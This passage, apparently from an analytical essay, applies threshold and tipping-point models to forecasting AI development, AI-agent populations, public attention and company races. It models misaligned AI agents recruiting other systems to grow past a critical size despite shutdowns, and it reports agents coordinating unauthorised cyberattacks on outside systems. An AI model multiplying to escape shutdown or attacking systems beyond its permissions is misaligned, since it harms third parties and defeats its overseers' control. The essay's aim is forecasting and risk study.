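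### Explaining surprises and predicting change

Threshold models can predict change if somebody has measured the thresholds, though they are better known for explaining why change is hard to predict. Granovetter described a test by David Dozier, who had records of the month in which women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier inferred each woman's threshold from how many others had adopted before her. He used 18 villages to work out how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five.

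Dozier's predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. They were far better when the characteristics explained more than half, and many were almost exactly right. Granovetter advised caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions began, so Dozier's success was partly hindsight. The results still suggest that a threshold forecast needs fairly good data on individuals before it beats a simpler method.

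The extreme sensitivity in Granovetter's crowds may also be partly an artefact. His people never act early and never hesitate once enough others have joined. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them make mistakes. At each step, a person takes part with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already taking part, and *m* sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, a person whose threshold is ten points above the current level has a 12% chance of joining anyway. At 30 points above, the chance is about 0.2%.

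They applied this to the crowd at Granovetter's critical value, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds strictly, nearly everyone joined in about a quarter of the random crowds, and the riot failed in the rest. When people occasionally made mistakes, participation reached 100% within about 25 steps, or ten steps in crowds of 1,000, and the differences between crowds almost vanished. Someone was always likely to act on impulse and fill the gap where the riot would have stalled.

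Groups of ten stayed unpredictable because they had too few people for a lucky mistake to come at the right moment, and because one unusual member made a large difference. Even in groups of 100, the same mistakes made the outcome harder to predict where people were less willing to join, because riots that would reliably have failed under strict thresholds sometimes took off.

Group size may be the most useful part of this result for AI forecasting. A public of millions could respond to its members' thresholds in a fairly regular way, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies, so whether they follow one another could depend on one chief executive's preferences.

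### A committed quarter

Thresholds are easier to study in a laboratory, where researchers control what people see. In 2018, the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues recruited ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Members repeatedly met in pairs and earned money when both suggested the same name for a picture of a stranger. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added participants who always used a different name.

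The newcomers made up roughly 15 to 35% of each group. When they were about a quarter or more, the rest of the group dropped the old name and adopted theirs, while smaller minorities failed to change it. The groups were so small that one extra person could determine whether the name changed.

A simple calculation shows why a small change in the minority's size could matter so much. Suppose people switch names when more than half of their last 12 partners used the new one. If 15% of the group always uses the new name, a person will meet that condition about 0.07% of the time. If 25% does, a person will meet it about 1.4% of the time, roughly 20 times as often. Each person who switches then makes everyone else more likely to switch.

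The experiment showed that tipping points can occur among people under controlled conditions, but the exact figure is much less general. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, beyond the money they earned for matching, and the committed minority never wavered. By contrast, pausing a training run costs an AI company money, and a public pledge to do so can lapse.

Estimates from other settings vary widely. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) notes that theoretical models put the critical share between 10 and 40%. Accounts of real social change put it at 30 to 40% for women in leadership positions and 0.3% for some linguistic and political changes. In a company with 1,000 employees, the critical number could therefore be anywhere from three people to 400. A forecaster who applied the 25% figure to an AI company's staff or a group of governments would be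 guessing.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with language models. They paired up copies of a model at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet the populations settled on shared names without central instruction. Committed minorities could overturn those conventions, but the share required depended heavily on the names. Some conventions collapsed without committed agents, while others changed only when committed agents were a majority.

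Flint and colleagues measured these differences systematically, using four openly available language models. They gave each population a small set of words and calculated the smallest share of committed agents that could move it from one word to another. They checked this calculation, which applies to large populations, against simulations of interacting agents.

The critical share often depended on the direction of the change. In populations of one DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the shares were much closer, at 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. The shares for the same two words could also differ between models.

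A convention that resists one alternative may therefore give way to another, so a population could be moved indirectly. Suppose moving a population from A to B requires 50% of its members to be committed, but moving it from A to C requires 15% and from C to B requires 20%. A committed group of 20% could then move the population to B by way of C, but not directly. Even if each stage required a different group, the two groups would total 35%, which is still less than 50%.

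Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word required a smaller total share than the direct route. These shortcuts still complicate any threshold forecast, because one measured critical value may not be the lowest barrier. A forecaster would have to measure the alternatives too, and their number grows quickly with the number of conventions. Eight conventions have 56 possible direct changes, counting both directions, and 336 routes that pass through one other convention.

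### When agents conform

Opinions usually aren't interchangeable the way words for the same thing are. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from social justice to environmental policy. In their main simulations, 50 agents each held one of two opinions. The researchers picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought, and asked which opinion it supported. They repeated this many times, and no agent remembered earlier rounds.

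The chance that an agent chose opinion A closely followed

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B, *h* is the agent's own preference for A, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, a mild preference for A. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. At this strength of conformity, a preference above about 0.27 would eventually bring the group back to A. If β were 1 or less, the group couldn't get stuck on B.

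More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck with Gemma 3 27B, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the predictions by starting groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion they would not normally favour. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups kept that opinion from those on which they switched to the one they normally favoured.

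They also added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite view, and the group kept that view after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents changed the group's view only while they were present. Measuring each agent's preferences at one moment would not have shown which opinion the group held, because that also depended on the group's history.

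Physicists use the same equation for magnets, so the comparison with a phase transition is better founded than most such comparisons. De Marzo and colleagues measured the conformity and the bias, calculated critical values from them, and found that the predicted tipping points closely tracked those in the simulations. In the paper's title, "misalignment" means that a group supports an opinion contrary to the one it would otherwise reach, whether or not that opinion is harmful.

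In all of these experiments, agents chose from short lists and exchanged no arguments. Agents working on a real project can explain their choices, check facts and refuse to follow a bad majority. They can also spread a mistake by explaining it convincingly. The experiments show that groups of language models can have critical masses, but the sizes they measured are specific to the models, prompts and choices tested.

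### A critical population of agents

A group of agents may also have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) modelled a population of misaligned AI agents that tries to grow, for example by recruiting other AI systems. They took the idea of a critical size from the strong Allee effect in ecology, in which animals that survive better in groups die out if their population falls below a certain size.

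Their central equation is

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

A population of *N* agents tries to add more agents, and each attempt takes an average time τ. The chance that all *N* agents succeed in a joint attempt is *p*(*N*). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, the population loses a share μ of its members because people shut them down or they run out of resources. The population grows only when κ*p*(*N*) > μ, or equivalently, when *p*(*N*) > μ/κ.

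If each agent works alone, its chance of success doesn't depend on how many others there are. Additions and losses are then both proportional to the population size *N*, so whether the population grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size. Only a change in the agents' individual abilities or their surroundings can reverse the trend. Collaboration creates a critical population because larger groups succeed more often.

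Suppose a success adds one agent for every two already there, so κ is 0.5, and the population loses a tenth of its members in each period, so μ is 0.1. The chance of success then has to exceed 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Suppose also that ten agents succeed 5% of the time and that larger groups do better according to

*p*(*N*) = 1 − 0.95(*N*/10)^−0.1

Each doubling of the population then cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 7%. Setting *p*(*N*) to 0.2 gives *N* = 10 × (0.95/0.8)^10, or about 56.

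| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected change in population per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | −7.5% |
| 30 | 15% | −2.6% |
| 56 | 20% | about 0 |
| 100 | 25% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 40% | +10% |

The individual agents are equally capable in every row. A developer that tested 10 or even 30 of them would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe.

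The critical population is very sensitive to the inputs. If the population lost 15% of its members each period instead of 10%, the critical population would rise from 56 to about 210. If the exponent were −0.05 instead of −0.1, so that extra agents helped less, the critical population would be about 310. Crawley and Tanaka's own example uses an exponent of −0.035 and gives 463.

Chance also matters near the threshold, because the equation describes the average outcome. In the example, a population of 60 is above the threshold, but its joint attempt still fails about four times in five. One failure leaves 54 agents, which is below the threshold.

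Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They assume that resources don't run short as the population grows and that larger groups are no easier to detect. If defenders notice larger groups sooner, μ rises with *N*, and there may be no size at which the population can sustain itself. They also model only what would happen if agents tried to multiply, and don't address whether agents would want to.

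### When more agents help

The critical population depends on how much a group gains from each additional agent. There is little public evidence on this. OpenAI has published results for groups of one, four and 16 copies of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on SEC-Bench Pro, a security test, and on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to those results at five settings for how long the model reasons.

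According to the fitted curves, using 16 agents instead of one reduced the failure rate by 7 to 17% on the security test and by 27 to 60% on the search test. Searching is easier to divide up, since several agents can look in different places at once. Extra agents helped less on the search test when each agent reasoned for longer, but on the security test they helped most at the longest reasoning setting.

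With the values from the security test, the critical population in the worked example would range from about 120 to about 9,700. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending these curves, because each is fitted to three group sizes, and many other curves would fit the same data. Neither test measures whether agents can add to their own numbers. The paper cites one study with larger groups, in which success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents.

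Adding agents can also make results worse. Researchers led by Yubin Kim argued in 2026 that as language models become more capable, they can stop benefiting from collaboration. Splitting up work helps most when the parts are independent, as when ten agents search ten archives. If each step depends on the one before, as in a chess game, extra agents can do little except exchange messages, and misunderstandings can make the group perform worse than a single agent.

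Crawley and Tanaka tried two ways of adding such problems to their own example:

- A bottleneck, such as one agent that has to check everyone's work, limits the group's useful output. The critical population rises from 463 to about 550. If the gain from collaboration is below a minimum value, no population can grow at all.
- Unavoidable congestion makes useful output fall once the group is too big. The population then grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents, and larger populations shrink back. If surplus agents can simply stay idle or form separate groups, this upper limit disappears.

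OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem in 2026, more than 600 times the largest group in its published security results. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled tests, measuring how success changes, and repeating the measurements for each new model. These tests would supply the critical population, which the threshold forecast lacks. A developer could then compare that figure with the number of agents it planned to use, which the developer controls.

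### Letters and matching pledges

The human models also apply to the people who build AI. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, as part of his call for a slowdown, had committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" gathered signatures in 2026.

In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic acted with a threshold of 0 and OpenAI's threshold could have been 1. If three more companies had thresholds of 2, 3 and 4, all five would eventually make the commitment. If the third company's threshold were 3 instead, only the first two would. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, and Macy and Evtushenko found the behaviour of groups of this size hard to predict.

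The pledges may also have had a common cause. In late August, OpenAI and METR had published reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside computer systems. Every laboratory head could read them. Granovetter illustrated this problem with an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street open their umbrellas at the same time, probably in response to the rain and not to one another.

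Altman's promise to match Anthropic is evidence that he was responding at least partly to Amodei, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have done nothing otherwise. OpenAI also paused training after incidents involving its own agents, and those pauses are easier to explain as direct reactions to the incidents.

The signatures on the letter are harder to interpret. Suppose a letter has 100 signatures after one day, 200 after two and 400 after three. Each signatory may be persuading one more person a day. But the count would be the same if the number of people who had heard about some alarming event doubled every day, and the same small share of them signed without looking at who else had.

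Recording the order of signatures wouldn't show whether people signed because others had. By Dozier's method, the 401st person to sign would have a threshold of 400, even if that person had never seen the list. The method would also assign thresholds to people opening umbrellas in the rain, though they are responding to the rain and not to each other. Knowing who works with whom helps less than it seems to, because colleagues tend to read the same news and hold similar views before any of them signs. If a letter is published with hundreds of names already attached, the order in which they signed may not be public.

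An experiment could separate the two explanations. The organisers of a letter could show the current number of signatures to a random half of invitees and hide it from the rest. If those who saw a large number signed more often, the difference would measure how much people influenced one another. The organisers could also show the two groups different lists of prominent signatories to learn whose names mattered most. No equivalent experiment exists for only a few companies, and the best evidence would be private records of what each company planned before its rivals announced anything.

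Kuran's argument also implies that employees who fear for their careers may agree with a letter and not sign it, so a low count can conceal wide support. If signing becomes the respectable thing to do, the count can instead overstate support. Similarly, a chief executive who promises to slow down if every rival does so gains some goodwill and risks little, provided that the condition seems unlikely to be met. Such a promise is therefore weak evidence of the company's real threshold, and the company might not keep it even if the condition were met.

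The distinction affects forecasts of when AI development might slow. If companies react separately to the same events, a forecaster should estimate how often serious incidents will happen and how strongly each company will respond. If they are mainly waiting for one another, one company's decision to slow down could lead several others to slow down too, and a merger or a change of chief executive could matter as much as another incident.

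## Sudden shifts in public and political attention

Voters and legislators react to alarming events and to one another. They may ignore a problem for years and then demand action within weeks, even if the problem has grown steadily. Political scientists and physicists have built threshold models of these bursts of attention. The models could help forecast when governments will regulate AI.

### How issues rise and fade

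In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to any one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and remains unsolved. He had noticed that public concern about the environment was growing much faster than the environment was changing.

Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed, although conditions are often worse then than when the public later takes notice. Dramatic events then alert everyone else, and people feel confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. Gradually they realise that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the problem. People then become discouraged or bored and lose interest, and another issue usually replaces the first. In the last stage the problem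 gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that politicians created at the height of concern usually survive.

Downs said the stages could vary in length, so the cycle gives the order of events but not their timing. He expected it only for problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and have no lasting drama. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of his essay, points out that the economy is a constant concern in opinion polls while most other issues come and go.

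AI fits this description only partly. A powerful group benefits from rapid AI development. But 84% of American voters saw AI as a threat to the country's workers in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. More capable systems also keep causing dramatic incidents. If AI takes many people's jobs, concern about it could last as long as concern about the economy does.

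### Why governments respond late and then strongly

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the term "punctuated equilibrium" for a pattern in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short burst. Their later paper, *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), offers an explanation.

If officials adjusted each budget in proportion to many separate pieces of evidence, the yearly changes would roughly follow a bell curve, because high and low readings would often cancel out. Jones and Baumgartner demonstrated this with five simulated indicators, none of which followed a bell curve on its own. They measured kurtosis, which is higher when extreme values are more common and equals 3 for a bell curve. The combined indicators had a kurtosis of 2.94 when weighted equally and 5.65 when one indicator got 80% of the weight. Real officials can't watch everything,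 so they rely on a few indicators and have to make large corrections when a neglected one becomes impossible to ignore.

Institutions add what Jones and Baumgartner call friction. A bill needs the support of committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents can block it at each stage. In their simulation, the government's response is

β*S* if *S* is greater than *C*, and λβ*S* otherwise

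where *S* is the pressure for change, including any left over from earlier periods. *C* is the threshold, λ is the share of the pressure that the government deals with below the threshold, and β sets how strongly it responds in general.

Suppose a problem adds one unit of pressure each year, the threshold *C* is 4.5 and β is 1. If the government does nothing below the threshold, it responds with five units at once in the fifth year. If it deals with 10% of the pressure each year, the burst comes in the sixth year. If it deals with half, the pressure never rises above two units, so there is no burst. In this example, dealing with about 22% a year is enough to prevent one. Modest early measures can therefore make a later upheaval less likely. The simulation also allows pressure to disappear by itself.

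The main evidence comes from US federal budgets between 1947 and 2003. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* explains that Jones and Baumgartner combined the yearly inflation-adjusted percentage changes for some 60 spending categories. A typical programme grew by about 4% a year. There were far more tiny changes than a bell curve would produce, and more very large ones. The bell curve they drew for comparison had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If it were centred on 4%, a budget would at least double in only about one case in 1,500. Some of the actual increases were so extreme that the raw data had a standard deviation of 343. Other researchers found similar patterns in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

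The simulation produced a similar shape, though the real budgets had even more very small and very large changes. Jones and Baumgartner concluded that friction couldn't fully explain the data, almost certainly because the simulation left out the limits of officials' attention and the way political action can lead to more political action.

Other explanations could also fit the budget data. If military spending swings widely and spending on courts hardly moves, the changes in each could follow a bell curve, but a chart combining them would still show more tiny and very large changes than a single bell curve would. A war can also outweigh every other influence on a year's budget, and then the reasoning that many influences cancel out doesn't apply. Large changes are clearly more common than the simplest model of budgeting implies, but that alone doesn't show that pressure had built up behind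 a threshold.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) provides more direct support by comparing the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three countries, friction increased at later stages of policymaking. If the same is true of AI policy, legislators will probably hold hearings soon after an incident but take much longer to pass laws or change budgets.

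### One event, many mentions

Conversation can amplify the response to an event. In a self-exciting model of attention, each mention of a subject triggers *n* further mentions on average, much as each infection in an epidemic causes others. If *n* is below 1, an outside event that prompts one news story leads to an average of 1/(1 − *n*) stories in total.

A count of stories therefore can't show how important the event was. A hundred stories could come from an event that directly prompted 50 of them if *n* was 0.5, or just one if *n* was 0.99.

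The timing of a burst of attention reveals more than its size. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) used a self-exciting model to study daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos either got little attention or had views that rose and fell at random. The other half a million had bursts of three kinds.

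| Cause of the burst | Growth before the peak | Share of all views on the peak day | Views on day *t* after the peak fall as | Day 10 compared with day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little sharing | very little | at least 80% | 1/*t*^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside event, a lot of sharing | very little | 20–80% | 1/*t*^0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | substantial | 20% or less | 1/*t*^0.2 | 63% |

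Searches for "tsunami" jumped immediately after the Asian disaster of December 2004 and then declined slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" grew for some time before the film's release and then declined at a similar pace.

The model derives all three rates of decline from a single parameter, θ, which describes how long people take to act on something they have seen. The rates are 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ, and a value of 0.4 for θ fitted all three. Crane and Sornette also found that videos whose views declined most slowly after the peak had much more growth in views before it, as the model predicted.

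Political attention may follow similar rules. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* describes research that used newspaper databases to track several social reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001. These reactions also declined roughly as a power of time. The paper suggests that *n* might differ between countries, so the same shock could cause a much larger reaction in one country than in another.

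Estimating *n* would be harder for AI because new events keep interrupting the decline. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. News of the attack had barely a month to fade before OpenAI and METR published their reports on it. A forecaster who treated all that coverage as a response to one event would overestimate *n*.

### How much attention AI gets

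Most Americans worry about AI, but voters rank it below most other political issues. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted the government to make sure people stay in control of it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Yet AI came eleventh out of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), where 44% of voters called it very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. According to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years.

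These polls measure concern at one time, and detecting a jump requires asking the same question several times. Headlines can suggest a jump that nobody measured. The Greek site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* announced that AI had entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, but the survey had never included specific questions about AI before. Its interviews took place in April 2026, before the July incidents.

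In the best available comparison, 62% of voters in an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, about the same share as in August 2025. Between those polls, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 3.6 hours to at least 16, and the July incidents took place. Neither seems to have had a lasting effect on this belief. But concern could have risen and fallen again between the polls, or people who were already worried could have become much more worried.

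*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. Two yearly figures can't show whether the increase was gradual or followed a particular event. Both figures also date from well after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they can't be used to test whether the release caused a sudden shift.

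Monthly polls may not be precise enough either. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, the share of Americans naming an economic problem was 28% in July 2026, 38% in August and 31% in September. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) reports that the share naming immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February, but it had been 19% in December, so the rise mostly reversed a drop the month before. Survey dates matter too. Gallup (2026) ran its July survey from 1 to 19 July, so the results can't reflect OpenAI's statement that it identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

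A jump in attention with no apparent cause may also follow a change that official figures don't yet show. Rowland, in *Poll*, notes that the share of voters who put inflation among their top three issues rose from 41% to 46% between August and October 2026, although the latest published inflation rate was 3.4% both times. Figures published a week later put it at 3.7%, with petrol prices up 9.1% in September alone. Voters may have noticed prices rising before the official figures showed it. Similarly, people who use AI at work could notice an improvement that benchmarks don't show.

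### Matching jumps to events

People can find an event to explain almost any jump in attention to AI. If there were 20 notable releases or incidents a year, all at least two weeks apart, about three quarters of all dates would fall within two weeks after one of them. Most jumps would therefore come soon after an event even if they happened at random. Jones and Baumgartner similarly argue that an outside event can explain any particular large budget change, but not why large changes are so common.

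In a fairer test, researchers would choose a list of events before looking at the attention data. They could then count news stories, hearings and bills each week and check whether jumps were more common after those events than at other times. If attention followed capability instead, it should rise steadily with measures such as time horizons, even in months without a major release or incident. Bill counts would need particular care because legislators in different states often copy one another's proposals.

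American AI policy in 2026 looks a little like a case of friction. In the Reuters poll, 57% of voters said the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress, which had not agreed on any legislation to limit the technology. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord, which in the friction model could count as a partial response that relieves some pressure. But the delay has simpler explanations. Legislators disagree about what to do, Donald Trump argues that limits would help China, and most voters care more about other issues. Nobody has measured the pressure or the threshold, so nobody can use the model to tell whether Congress is close to acting.

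### Whether attention affects the date

These models could help forecast when governments will act. After a month, attention to an AI incident would be at about 13% of its first-day level if it declined as 1/*t*^0.6, and at less than 1% if it declined as 1/*t*^1.4. Reuters expected members of Congress to stay away from Washington until after the election on 3 November, so most of the attention to an incident in early October could have faded before they returned. However, these rates come from YouTube, and political attention may fade more slowly.

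Sudden shifts in attention don't give a date for transformative AI. More public discussion of AI doesn't make a model able to do research sooner, and the public could panic about AI long before it is transformative or stay calm until long afterwards.

But attention can change the capability trend through money, chips and laws. In May, two months before the July incidents, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre near them (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Gallup). Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported local data centres, while 8% liked them. Even among voters who backed Republican candidates, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. If politicians respond by blocking construction, developers will have less compute to train models. Enthusiasm can have the opposite effect by attracting investors.

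How much opposition delays transformative AI depends mainly on how long the opposition lasts. At recent growth rates, effective compute would reach Cotra's median estimate for a brain-sized model in about 4.8 years. If opposition cut the growth of compute from 3.6-fold to twofold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would take 6.4 years. A six-month halt in compute growth would delay this by only about three months.

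Downs's last stage therefore matters most for a capability forecast, because a permanent licensing agency or a strict limit on new data centres could slow development long after the public had lost interest. A forecaster who thought such a restriction had a one-in-four chance of happening, and would cause the full 1.6-year delay if it did, should make the average forecast date about five months later.

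## When agreements and relationships stop holding

A law can slow AI companies in one country, but rival governments and companies that no law restrains will keep an agreement to slow down only as long as each thinks doing so is worthwhile. Game theorists, ecologists and sociologists model this kind of "relational stability", in which a relationship holds until some variable reaches a critical value and then breaks.

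### Why a promise lasts

Suppose two companies agree to avoid a risky kind of training, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each earns *R* that year. A company that breaks the agreement while the other complies earns a larger amount, *T*, that year. From then on neither trusts the other, so both race and earn *P* a year, which is less than *R*. Each company values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's.

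Complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Breaking the agreement is worth *T* now and δ*P*/(1 − δ) later. Complying is therefore at least as profitable if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the critical value is 2/4, or 0.5, so a company with a δ of 0.6 keeps the agreement. If *T*, the payoff for cheating, rises from 5 to 7, the critical value becomes 4/6, or 0.67, and the same company cheats.

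The value of δ also depends on how long the company expects the contest to last. Suppose it discounts the future by 10% a year and sees a 20% chance each year that the contest will end for good. Then δ is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the agreement holds. If a new forecast leads the company to raise that chance to 50%, δ falls to 0.45 and the agreement breaks down, although neither company has changed its costs or its opinion of the other. A forecast that transformative AI is close could therefore weaken an agreement to slow it down, if companies think the first to build it will win everything. A known final year is even worse for the agreement, because neither company has a reason to comply in that year, so neither has a reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the start.

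The formula predicts breakdowns better than it predicts new agreements. An agreement can survive above the critical value, but two companies will still race if each expects the other to.

### Races that could end in disaster

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add a shared danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed share *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does.

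The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs. The lower, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. The higher, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about half (α = 0.4) and cuts its rival's by nearly a fifth (β = 0.2). If the risk doesn't depend on how far the firms' development gets ahead of safety, the cutoffs are as follows.

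| Speed of safety research | Lasting restraint is impossible | Restraint and racing are both possible | Permanent racing no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | risk below 10% a year | 10–18% | above 18% |
| Three-quarters of full speed | below 5% | 5–10% | above 10% |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if they both held back, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that races regardless, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The model also implies that if safety research runs at half speed, a technical fix that cuts the yearly risk from 12% to 8% makes lasting restraint impossible, which could leave the firms in more danger than before.

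Secrecy makes restraint harder too, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 25% a year and the risk is 10.4% a year, restraint can last only if hidden progress is discovered within about eight months. If the risk is 11.3%, the limit is 17 months, and at 14% it is about four years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in evaluators who work inside AI companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow.

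In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached the opposite conclusion with an older model, in which danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the newer model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and that prospect deters the rival. Real companies can respond to each other, which favours the newer model, but they may also take more risks when they learn they are behind.

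An experiment with 338 people suggests that they would. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was 50% faster and paid more immediately, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, so δ was 0.8 for a player who cared only about total winnings.

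Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Seeing the rival make an unsafe choice raised a player's odds of making one in the next round by 80 to 90%. Players who were ahead seemed to take fewer risks, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance.

If companies behave like the players, the size of the risk will be a poor predictor of when they stop cooperating. But companies may behave differently, because the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, while the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ruins both firms. AI systems may not behave like the players either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models in the same game chose more extreme policies than people did.

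### When a network gets too large

The race models have two players. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a community of many species becomes more stable as it grows. He imagined *S* members, each of which would recover from a disturbance if left alone. Each member affects any other with probability *C*. The effects are random, some positive and some negative, with a typical strength σ relative to the speed of recovery. A large network of this kind almost certainly recovers from small disturbances if

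σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the value is above 1.

With σ = 0.3 and *C* = 0.1, a network of 100 members has a value of 0.95 and is stable, while one of 120 has a value of 1.04 and is not. The network can become unstable at about 111 members without any individual link becoming stronger. *SC* is roughly the number of others that affect each member, and the limit in this example is about 11, so a network of 10,000 can be stable if its links are sparse enough.

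The main objection is that real networks aren't random. The ecologists Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 how much the pattern of links matters. The network in the example stays stable up to about 840 members if every link helps one side and harms the other, as with predators and prey, but only up to about 40 if both sides of each link gain or lose together. Also, instability means only that small disturbances grow, which may lead to a new arrangement rather than a collapse.

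May's result is about large networks, so we can infer little from it about a handful of AI companies. It applies better to large groups of AI agents. A developer could change one agent's output, count how many others change their behaviour, and see whether the disturbance fades.

### Friends of friends

Sociologists who study structural balance consider three parties balanced if all are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. If one party has two friends who are enemies of each other, the relationships are under strain.

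Suppose the United States and an ally both treat China as a rival. If the United States then befriends China, the ally has to make peace with China too, or the United States will find it hard to stay close to both. A change in one relationship can therefore lead to changes in others. Among six companies that all get along, a quarrel between two of them strains four of the 20 possible trios.

This theory can produce a critical value. In a 2005 model by the physicists Tibor Antal, Paul Krapivsky and Sidney Redner, a strained trio either reconciles its two enemies or turns one of its friendships hostile. In a very large network, hostility dies out if strained trios reconcile at least half the time, and persists otherwise. Nobody has measured that share for governments or AI companies, and their relationships are rarely just friendly or hostile. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s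 best option to contain chip row*, for example, describes a warm meeting between the two presidents in November 2026, days after Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology.

### Links that spread large losses

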